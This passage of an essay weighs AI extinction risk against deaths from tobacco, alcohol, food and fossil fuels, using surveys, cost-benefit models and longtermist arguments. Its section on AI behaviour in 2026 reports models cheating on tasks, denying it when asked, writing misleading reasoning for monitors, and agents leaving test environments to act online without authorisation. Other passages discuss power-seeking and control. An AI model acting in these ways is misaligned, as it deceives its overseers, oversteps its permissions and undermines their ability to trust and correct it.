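People who work on AI safety give higher numbers, with a median of 25 per cent at the summit. Well-known individuals do too, although they often mean something other than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's 20 per cent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a list of estimates that includes Geoffrey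 Hinton's at 50 per cent.

These people know the subject well, but many of them chose it because they were worried. People who are merely interested in the subject also seem to give high estimates. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the audience's average answer to a question adapted from the researchers' survey was 50.5 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

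A 1 to 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 is near the middle of these answers. This range summarises opinions, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. It covered 24 risks from AI, and the experts rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as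 before, and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

Average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030:

| | No new efforts | Practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new efforts, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. With new efforts, five stayed above 10 per cent: the top three in the table, environmental harm at 12 per cent, and inequality and unemployment at 11 per cent. None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

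These figures are much higher than the forecasts of extinction because "catastrophic" here includes much smaller harms. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a wave of computer crime could qualify without killing anybody. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and tobacco kills that many roughly every seven weeks. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier tournaments set the threshold at around 800 million deaths, which would still leave most of humanity alive, and produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

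One also cannot add the 24 risks together, because they overlap. For example, an AI that helps make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no past cases, such as misalignment.

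The study is more useful for comparing AI risks with one another. On average, the experts rated the severity of false information at 3.44 out of 5 and dangerous capabilities at 3.49, so they evidently saw no sharp divide between harm from today's AI products and danger from more powerful systems. They also didn't agree on a single greatest worry. When each named three, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at only 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power at 23.5 per cent.

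The experts agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They gave most of the responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues observe that a developer who slows down for safety bears the cost alone, while everyone shares the benefit. The danger is therefore partly an external cost, like exhaust fumes. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which remedies would work.

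### How AI systems behaved in 2026

Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in virtually every field, does not yet exist. Mills reports that even the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI fall short of it. They have improved greatly, however, and an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

Recent breakthroughs at the two companies shocked researchers, according to Mills. The models have rapidly improved at reasoning about mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research.

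More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer think the strongest models are safe to release, and that the models are difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

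Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the models, so her article is better evidence of what employees fear than of how dangerous the models are. A company gains little from news that it can't safely sell its best product, so it is hard to believe that these warnings are advertising, as sceptics sometimes say of such warnings.

Outsiders can test the models that companies do release. Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 per cent. The lowest rates suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But even at 0.8 per cent, an agent would cheat on 8,000 of every million tasks, and a model that recognises a test may cheat less than it would in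 ordinary use.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five of the leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AI agents have also left their test environments and taken unauthorised actions online. Stokel-Walker describes this kind of behaviour in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

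Cheating may also lead to worse behaviour. In an Anthropic study from August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This supports the claim that flawed rewards can produce goals nobody intended.

An AI agent that cheats on a task is usually still trying to get a good score on it, so cheating doesn't show that the agent's goals would lead it to seek power over humanity. As of December 2026, it remains speculative that people will build an AI far more capable than themselves, that it would sacrifice humanity for its goals, and that it would succeed.

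### Would a system want that much power?

Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals but doubts that AI systems would pursue it whatever the consequences. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but quite safe. The extinction argument works only if AI systems care so little about people that they would accept humanity's ruin in exchange for power.

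Thorstad thinks today's language models make this less likely, because they understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. When Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives without causing needless harm.

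That is weak evidence, since a model can answer a moral question correctly and still behave badly. The models that cheated and then wouldn't admit it weaken this part of Thorstad's case. His main point stands, because cheating on a computing task doesn't show that a system would kill people to complete one.

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour keeping power. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, works by counting possible outcomes. Suppose a robot can switch itself off or enter a room and settle in any of three places. If nobody knows which of the four outcomes it values most, there is a 75 per cent chance that it will avoid switching itself off. With 99 places in the room, the chance rises to 99 per cent.

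In reply, Thorstad replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the robot can never leave and in which it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 300 states and the room has three, the same counting gives a 99 per cent chance that the robot will choose Dreamland. Unless AI can be made safe this easily, counting possible goals is a poor guide to what a trained system will do. Thorstad prefers a comparison with human behaviour. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the street.

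Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He agrees that one often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals, since a bank is more useful for some purposes and a laboratory for others. But control of nearly everything is better for almost any goal. The prediction that AI systems will seek power is therefore more reliable for systems with a good chance of getting absolute power. Today's systems have no such chance, so their good behaviour is only limited reassurance about later ones. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because training away the tendency to seek power may turn out to be easy.

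Grace raises a related doubt in her 2022 essay for AI Impacts. She argues that a system can work towards a goal without seizing every opportunity to advance it. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees. In theory, a relentless version might build a mining empire to pay for better heating, but customers would prefer one that does much less. She also questions whether small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Programs that learn to draw faces from examples rarely leave out the nose, and systems might learn human values equally well.

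Grace thought people might mostly want systems that turn one thing into another, such as image generators, and have little need for agents. That looks much less likely now that companies use agents for long, complicated jobs. Her doubt about relentless goals is largely unaffected, since an agent can work all day on software without wanting to control the world.

### Machines that need people

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that an AI would depend on people for its survival, because people mine the metals, make the chips and run the power stations. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and protect humanity, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and robots improve more slowly than software.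 Each step towards automation would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

This is a good argument against sudden extinction in the near future. Progress in 2026 has made the essay's remarks about how easily AI fails at logic out of date, but a system that can prove famous theorems still depends on people for its electricity. The argument is less reassuring over a century, because companies have commercial reasons to automate mines and factories, and an AI system could wait for them to finish or pay people to help. The checkpoints work only if people recognise the danger and are willing to give up the profits.

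Richards and colleagues also point out that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. When plants spread in the Late Devonian period, over 350 million years ago, they changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species. The researchers use this example to show that intelligence doesn't decide who survives. It also shows that one form of life can destroy others without competing with them or meaning any harm, which is what people who fear AI have in mind.

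An AI's dependence on people also does not prevent misuse, because a group that wanted to kill everyone would not care whether its AI kept running afterwards.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and habits change slowly. They think even a clever system has only the power people give it, and they expect people to keep control by ordinary means, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting what those systems can access.

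The results of 2026 count against anyone who expected AI's abilities to improve slowly. They count less against Narayanan and Kapoor, who are mainly concerned with how fast people put inventions to use. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, doesn't change how a hospital is run. But some of the danger could come before a technology spreads, because a laboratory can use a new model on its own computers at once. The employees who spoke to Mills were worried about models used in this way, and their accounts also suggest that ordinary means of control are already under strain.

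In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI has achieved impressive things in his field but doubts that it can keep improving itself without people. He argues that present systems get better at objectives people set for them, whereas the great advances in science came from new concepts. He compares AI researchers to chemists, who can make many of the parts of a living cell but can't assemble them into a cell that sustains itself.

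If he is right, an AI is unlikely to redesign itself rapidly for now. That would lower the risk and give people more time, but some danger would remain because human researchers could supply the new ideas themselves. A system that couldn't discover another theory of relativity might also still be dangerous if it were much better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.

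## Weighing both harms by their effect on people alive now

If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people within ten years, the expected number of deaths is 83 million, or 8.3 million a year. By the most widely quoted estimate, the tobacco, alcohol, food and fossil fuel industries cause 19 million deaths a year, more than twice as many. The two tolls would be equal, at about 190 million deaths per decade, if the chance of extinction within ten years were about 2.3 per cent.

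An expected number of deaths is an average over all possible outcomes. In 99 cases out of 100, AI would not cause extinction, and in the remaining case it would kill everyone, whereas the industries' products kill people every year.

Both sides of the comparison are uncertain. A risk of 1 per cent per decade is high compared with most published forecasts, which centre on a 1 to 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the remaining 74 years, that is between 0.14 and 0.4 per cent per decade, or 1.1 to 3.4 million expected deaths a year. The figure would be higher if most of the danger came in the next ten years. A cautious count of deaths from tobacco, alcohol and fossil fuels is about 9 million a year. On a strict reading, only harm to third parties is evidence of overproduction, which reduces the count to the roughly 3 million deaths from secondhand smoke and fossil-fuel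 pollution.

### Counting years of life

Extinction would kill children as well as the old, and an average person alive today has roughly 40 years left. People who die from smoking usually lose fewer years than that. *Global health 2050* (2024), a report for *The Lancet*, estimates that people who start smoking early and never quit lose at least 10 to 13 years of life on average. Some of these smokers die of unrelated causes, so those who die from smoking must lose more than the average, perhaps 20 years.

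If 20 years is about right for all four industries, their products take 380 million years of life from people each year. Extinction would take 40 years from each of 8.3 billion people, or 332 billion years in total. The two harms are then equal at an extinction risk of about 1.1 per cent per decade, half the earlier figure.

Extinction risk per decade at which the two harms are equal:

| Present harm | Deaths a year | Counting deaths | Counting years of life |
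|---|---|---|---|
| Secondhand smoke and fossil-fuel pollution | 3 million | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Tobacco, alcohol and fossil fuels, cautious count | 9 million | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Four industries, usual estimate | 19 million | 2.3% | 1.1% |

Someone who thinks an old person's death is as bad as a young person's will prefer to count deaths. Either way, most of these thresholds are within the range of informed people's risk estimates, so neither harm is obviously larger for people alive now.

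### What an extra dollar would achieve

Which harm should come first depends on how much harm an extra dollar, or an extra hour of work, would prevent in each case. If a government could do nothing about the larger harm, for example, it should spend its money on the smaller one.

People who compare causes usually ask about scale (how much harm the problem does), neglect (how little others are already doing about it) and tractability (how far extra effort would reduce it). One can put the three together in a formula:

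lives saved per extra dollar = deaths × tractability ÷ current spending

Tractability here means the percentage by which deaths fall when spending rises by 1 per cent. Neglect matters because a 1 per cent rise costs less when current spending is low. It costs $10 million if the world spends $1 billion on a problem, but $1 billion if the world spends $100 billion. Early funders can also choose the best projects, so later money tends to achieve less.

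AI safety used to be extremely neglected. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, now spends far more than that. It committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists funders who together gave about $570 million in 2025 and were expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals include some money twice, and they leave out the AI companies' own safety research and most government spending.

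These sums are still small by the AI industry's standards. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), about 500 times what Manifund's funders gave to AI safety that year.

Tobacco control is neglected too. *CDC Grand Rounds* (2014), a review from the American public-health agency, found that governments collected nearly $133 billion a year in tobacco taxes, while the world spent less than $1 billion on tobacco control. Rich countries accounted for 97 per cent of that spending, which left under $30 million a year for the low- and middle-income countries where most smokers live.

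Tobacco kills about 7.2 million people a year, close to the 8.3 million expected deaths a year from a 1 per cent extinction risk per decade. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 per cent more money would reduce either toll by 1 per cent. An extra $185 million for AI safety would prevent 83,000 expected deaths, at about $2,200 each, while an extra $100 million for tobacco control would prevent 72,000, at about $1,400 each. The spending figures are too rough, and the tobacco figure too old, for this difference to mean much. But AI safety is no longer clearly the more neglected of the two, so the ranking depends mainly on tractability.

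AI safety may also need people more than money. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. An experienced researcher who joins the field may therefore add more than a donor who gives the equivalent of that researcher's salary.

### Tobacco tax as a yardstick

Researchers know a good deal about the effects of tobacco taxes. *CDC Grand Rounds* reports that people buy 4 to 7 per cent less tobacco for every 10 per cent rise in price. *Modelling the impact of raising tobacco taxes on public health and finance* simulates an extra tax of one international dollar (a dollar adjusted for local prices) on each pack of 20 cigarettes in 181 countries. The tax would raise the average price by 42 per cent, and the figures for the six world regions imply that people would buy about 18 per cent fewer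 cigarettes.

Raising cigarette prices by 50 per cent in 13 middle-income countries, including China and India, would add 449 million years of life among their 490 million male smokers, according to *The health, poverty, and financial consequences of a cigarette price increase*. The poorest fifth of the men would gain about a third of those years and the richest fifth about a twentieth, because poorer smokers are more likely to quit when prices rise. An AI policy would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.14 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.86 per cent, to save as many expected years of life among people alive now.

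The tax is also cheap. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, puts the cost at $3 to $70 for each disability-adjusted life-year saved in poorer countries. Smoking causes the loss of about 26 of these years per death, so preventing a death costs roughly $80 to $1,800. The $3 to $70 range is based on research from 2002, and after adjusting for inflation, preventing a death costs about $150 to $3,000 today.

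If preventing a death costs $3,000, $1 billion would prevent about 330,000 deaths. To match that, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.004 percentage points, or one in 25,000. If preventing a death costs $150, the AI safety spending would have to cut the chance by one in 1,250, although governments would probably run out of such cheap opportunities well before they had spent $1 billion.

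Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is the $160 million it approved for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research. At $3,000 per death prevented, the same money would prevent about 53,000 deaths from smoking. The grant does more for people alive now if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 156,000. That seems like a low threshold, but nobody could check whether Resolution had met it.

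The figures for tobacco are too favorable in one respect, because they cover only what a government spends on introducing and collecting a tax. A donor can't introduce a tax and has to pay for a campaign to get one passed. That adds to the cost, and the campaign may fail, especially against an industry that lobbies as hard as tobacco does.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out the right budget for AI safety. He begins with the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease that threatened to kill around 0.3 per cent of people. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones gives this comparison little weight because nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount.

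His model has a typical person who cares only about their own life and has to divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. They should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if they spent it on themselves. Let s be the share of income that goes to safety. Then

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1 per cent more on reducing it. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum, so that 1 per cent more spending would reduce a risk of 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. For the risk itself he uses 1 per cent. The value of life comes from the figure of about $10 million that American agencies use, which is roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives

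0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so the person should spend about 1.8 per cent of their income on safety.

In the full version, effectiveness depends on how much people have already spent. As a baseline, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

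Since nobody knows the right assumptions, he also ran the model 10 million times with different values. For example, the risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of runs. In 33.1 per cent of runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1 per cent would be too small to justify any spending.

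In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give an exact figure for the right amount to spend, but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

### A problem with the 15.8 per cent

The baseline result looks far too high on Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. If spending a full year's GDP removes half of that risk, the benefit is worth 0.3 of a year's GDP, less than a third of the cost. The return on the recommended budget is even lower. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and removes two thirds of the removable risk, which is worth 0.4 of a year's GDP.

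Each American would give up about $134,000 over the decade to reduce their own chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $33,000.

The model seems to use mismatched units. It compares the value of life with one year's consumption, but people give up part of their consumption for ten years. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 ten-year periods. With that change, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their 8.1 per cent is also too high, and the best budget should be zero in more than a third of the runs.

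Even after the correction, some spending on AI safety is worthwhile if the risk is above roughly 2.4 per cent per decade and half of it can be removed. Replacing 180 with 18 in the simple calculation still gives 0.18 per cent of GDP. For the United States that is about $56 billion a year, some 30 times what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026.

The simple and full versions disagree because they rest on different guesses about what small budgets would achieve. Jones's full model extrapolates the effect of the first few billion dollars from the effect of spending an entire year's GDP, and there is little reason to think this is reliable. The first few billion might pay for the most useful research, while later trillions might add very little. A better test is whether a particular list of measures is worth its price.

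### Shulman and Thornley's list

Shulman and Thornley take this approach in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They begin with the chance that a disaster will kill at least 5 billion people. For the next 100 years, they use Ord's figures of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

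A 17 per cent risk per century is about 1.85 per cent per decade if it stays constant. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people over that decade, so a disaster that kills 5 billion gives each person at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Multiplying 1.85 per cent by 5/9 gives 1.03 per cent. After allowing for people who will die of something else first, Shulman and Thornley put an average American's risk over the decade at about 1 per cent, around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

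More than half of this figure comes from AI, and that part is probably too high because Shulman and Thornley treat all of Ord's 10 per cent as a risk of mass death. His estimate also includes futures where people lose control but survive.

Shulman and Thornley propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. These include vaccines for the kinds of virus most likely to cause a pandemic, a network that monitors waste water for new germs, stronger nuclear treaties and research on AI safety. They assume that together these measures would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would lower the average American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which across 330 million people would save about 181,500 lives in expectation.

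At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Governments value future benefits less than present ones, and discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces the total to $646 billion, which is still more than the measures cost. If the measures reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits would be over five times the cost, even with the other cautious assumptions.

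Of the $319.6 billion total for the listed items, no more than $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for pandemics. The case for spending on pandemics doesn't depend on an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost.

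With the same value of life and discounting, spending $10 billion on reducing AI risk is worthwhile for Americans if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of their 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk would come from work on AI.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments can justify this spending without longtermism. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years are worth $517 billion, still more than the measures cost. If the argument were based on unborn people, voters would have to accept a premise that many reject, and it would justify sacrifices that no democratic government could keep imposing. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people pay only for what is worth the price to them. Shulman and Thornley expect this approach to reduce existential risk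 almost as much as a strictly longtermist policy would, because the most effective measures are also good value for people alive now.

One of their reasons has weakened since they wrote. They estimated that less than $100 million a year was spent on AI risk and argued that governments therefore had many easy opportunities to reduce the risk. Funders now expect to spend almost 20 times as much and have presumably taken some of those opportunities, although private donors can't pass laws or negotiate treaties.

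### How much safety the money buys

No one has measured how much spending lowers the risk from AI, and the guesses made by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley differ widely. On Jones's baseline, the first $400 billion would reduce the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume at least 0.1 percentage points for the same money, more than 20 times as much, although their list also covers pandemics and nuclear war.

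Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, is more optimistic still. Gan, an economist, models an AI company that divides its computing power between building stronger systems, making them safe and serving customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent. Both reductions depend on numbers Gan chose for how quickly safety research produces results.

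The cost of saving a life varies just as widely. The table below shows the results for people alive now if $10 billion of AI safety work reduces the risk of extinction by the amounts in the first column.

| Cut in extinction risk (percentage points) | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (about what Jones's baseline implies) | 9,000 | $1.1 million |
| 0.001 | 83,000 | $120,000 |
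| 0.01 | 830,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.04 | 3.3 million | $3,000 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 million | $1,200 |

At its most expensive, tobacco taxation costs as much per life saved as AI safety does in the fourth row. In the second row, AI safety costs far less than $10 million per life saved, so it would still be a reasonable use of American public money, but it would save about one fortieth as many lives per dollar as the tax.

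Tests of current models, such as Gray Swan's, can help donors choose between projects, but donors still have to guess how much a lower rate of cheating would reduce the chance of extinction.

### Stretching a price for small risks

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000 more in pay. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies. Economists therefore value a statistical life at $10 million, though none of the workers agreed to die for that sum.

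A fixed price per life makes less sense as the risk of death grows. At $10 million a life, a person should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, more than annual American output per person. To avoid a 20 per cent chance, they should pay $2 million, which most people don't have, so willingness to pay can't keep rising in proportion to the risk. But many people would refuse any sum offered for accepting a 20 per cent chance of death.

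Extinction also differs from many separate deaths. The workers know that if they die, their families will keep the money and other people will carry on with whatever they cared about. If everyone died at once, no one would be left to do either. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a small risk to their own life might pay much more to avoid the same risk to their children and everyone they know, so the usual price may be too low.

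This objection affects Jones more than Shulman and Thornley. Jones puts a price on an entire 1 per cent risk, while the measures Shulman and Thornley list would lower each person's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000, which is not far from the risks economists study. The rest of their case assumes only that a small reduction in the risk of dying with everyone else is worth at least as much as the same reduction in the risk of dying alone.

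### Preferring what has been tried

A donor can accept all this arithmetic and still prefer tobacco taxes. Suppose the donor thinks AI safety work saves a life for either $1,200 or $1.1 million, but doesn't know which. For $1 million, tobacco taxation at $3,000 a life saves about 333 lives, while AI safety work saves 833 at the lower cost and about one at the higher. The donor would have to think the lower cost at least 40 per cent likely before AI safety work saved more lives on average, and many people who take the risk seriously wouldn't be that confident.

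High estimates that rest on guesswork also deserve suspicion. If a donor looks at a hundred projects whose benefits nobody has measured and picks the one with the highest estimate, that project's benefits have probably been overestimated. Careful measurement reduces this problem.

But carried too far, this preference would stop anyone from preparing for a disaster that hasn't happened before. A country that waited for trial results would never have built defences against nuclear attack. A more reasonable policy is to reduce uncertain estimates, perhaps by a factor of ten.

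Some funders support both kinds of work. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 to global health programmes recommended by GiveWell. GiveWell looks for charities with strong evidence behind them. The contribution for 2026 is $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety that year. Good Ventures has an unusually large fortune to give away, though, and a donor with $1,000 may find it simpler to choose one kind of work.

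### The same price for present harms

If $10 million is the right value for a life that AI might end, it is also the right value for a life ended by smoking or polluted air. At that value, 19 million deaths a year come to $190 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. This total doesn't show that the death toll is wrong, because the $10 million reflects what Americans can afford to pay for safety, and most people who die from these products are not American.

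Jones's ratio avoids this difficulty because it values a life at 180 years of the person's own consumption. The four industries' products kill about 0.23 per cent of the world's people each year. Multiplying that by 180 gives a loss of about 41 per cent of a year's consumption, or 6.5 per cent on the strict count of 3 million deaths. An extinction risk of 1 per cent per decade, or 0.1 per cent a year, comes to 18 per cent. Valuing lives this way therefore gives the same ranking as counting deaths, and anyone persuaded by Jones's figures for AI should give equal weight to those for tobacco and smoke.

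Both sides of the comparison also need to count the same people. Shulman and Thornley include only American lives, since they are advising the American government. It is therefore fair to compare their $646 billion only with the value of American deaths from tobacco, alcohol, food and fuel, not with the value of all 19 million deaths worldwide.

Consent is harder to deal with, because the $10 million figure is based on workers who accepted a risk in return for pay. The method assumes that people's choices show what safety is worth to them. By the same reasoning, a smoker who understands the danger may value the pleasure more than the years they lose, and an economist would subtract that pleasure from the benefit of a tobacco tax. That subtraction is doubtful for addicted smokers, and it doesn't apply to people who never chose the risk, whether from secondhand smoke or AI.

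Tobacco taxation easily passes a cost-benefit test, even with generous allowances for lost pleasure. Where people consume $2,000 of goods a year, a life is worth $360,000 by Jones's ratio, or 120 times the highest estimate of what it costs to save one. AI safety work also passes the American test if it achieves even a small part of what Shulman and Thornley assume. A government that applied cost-benefit analysis consistently would do both, because any policy worth more than it costs passes, whether or not it is the best option.

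Ranking the two harms matters only when efforts to reduce them compete for something limited. A tobacco tax doesn't compete with AI safety for money, because it brings money in. In 2014 governments collected more than 130 times as much from tobacco taxes as they spent on tobacco control. A government that raised the tax could spend the extra revenue on AI safety research.

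## What changes when future generations count

Under the most pessimistic of the earlier assumptions, AI safety work costs $1.1 million per life saved among people alive now. If extinction would also prevent 100 trillion future lives, and those lives count, the cost falls to about $100 per life, less than even the most favourable estimate for a tobacco tax. Longtermists think future lives should count. If they are right about that and about the number, the comparison between the two harms is no longer close, and it hardly matters that nobody knows how much the spending reduces the risk.

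### The size of the future

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. Our galaxy belongs to a cluster of galaxies with about 10 trillion stars, whose energy is going to waste. If each star could support 10 billion people, humanity forgoes more than 10 trillion possible lives for every second that it delays settling there. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would use up less than 1 per cent of the time available. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth more than avoiding that delay.

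In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, that makes 10,000 trillion lives, so the argument doesn't depend on space travel. He proposes a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, defined as any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

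Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. Ordinary longtermism makes the far future only one key priority. Their lowest estimate of the number of future people is 100 trillion, which assumes 10 billion lives a century for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts. Their main estimate is much higher, at 10²⁴, because it allows for small chances that people will settle other planets or that computers will become conscious.

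Expected lives saved by cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million:

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.3 billion | 8,300 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate | 100 trillion | 100 million |
| Bostrom's estimate for the Earth alone | 10,000 trillion | 10 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ |

The 100 million people in the second row are about as many as the tobacco, alcohol, food and fossil fuel industries are usually estimated to kill in five years.

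Greaves and MacAskill compare work on AI with malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000. If there are 100 trillion future people, it saves an average of a billion lives, at $1 each.

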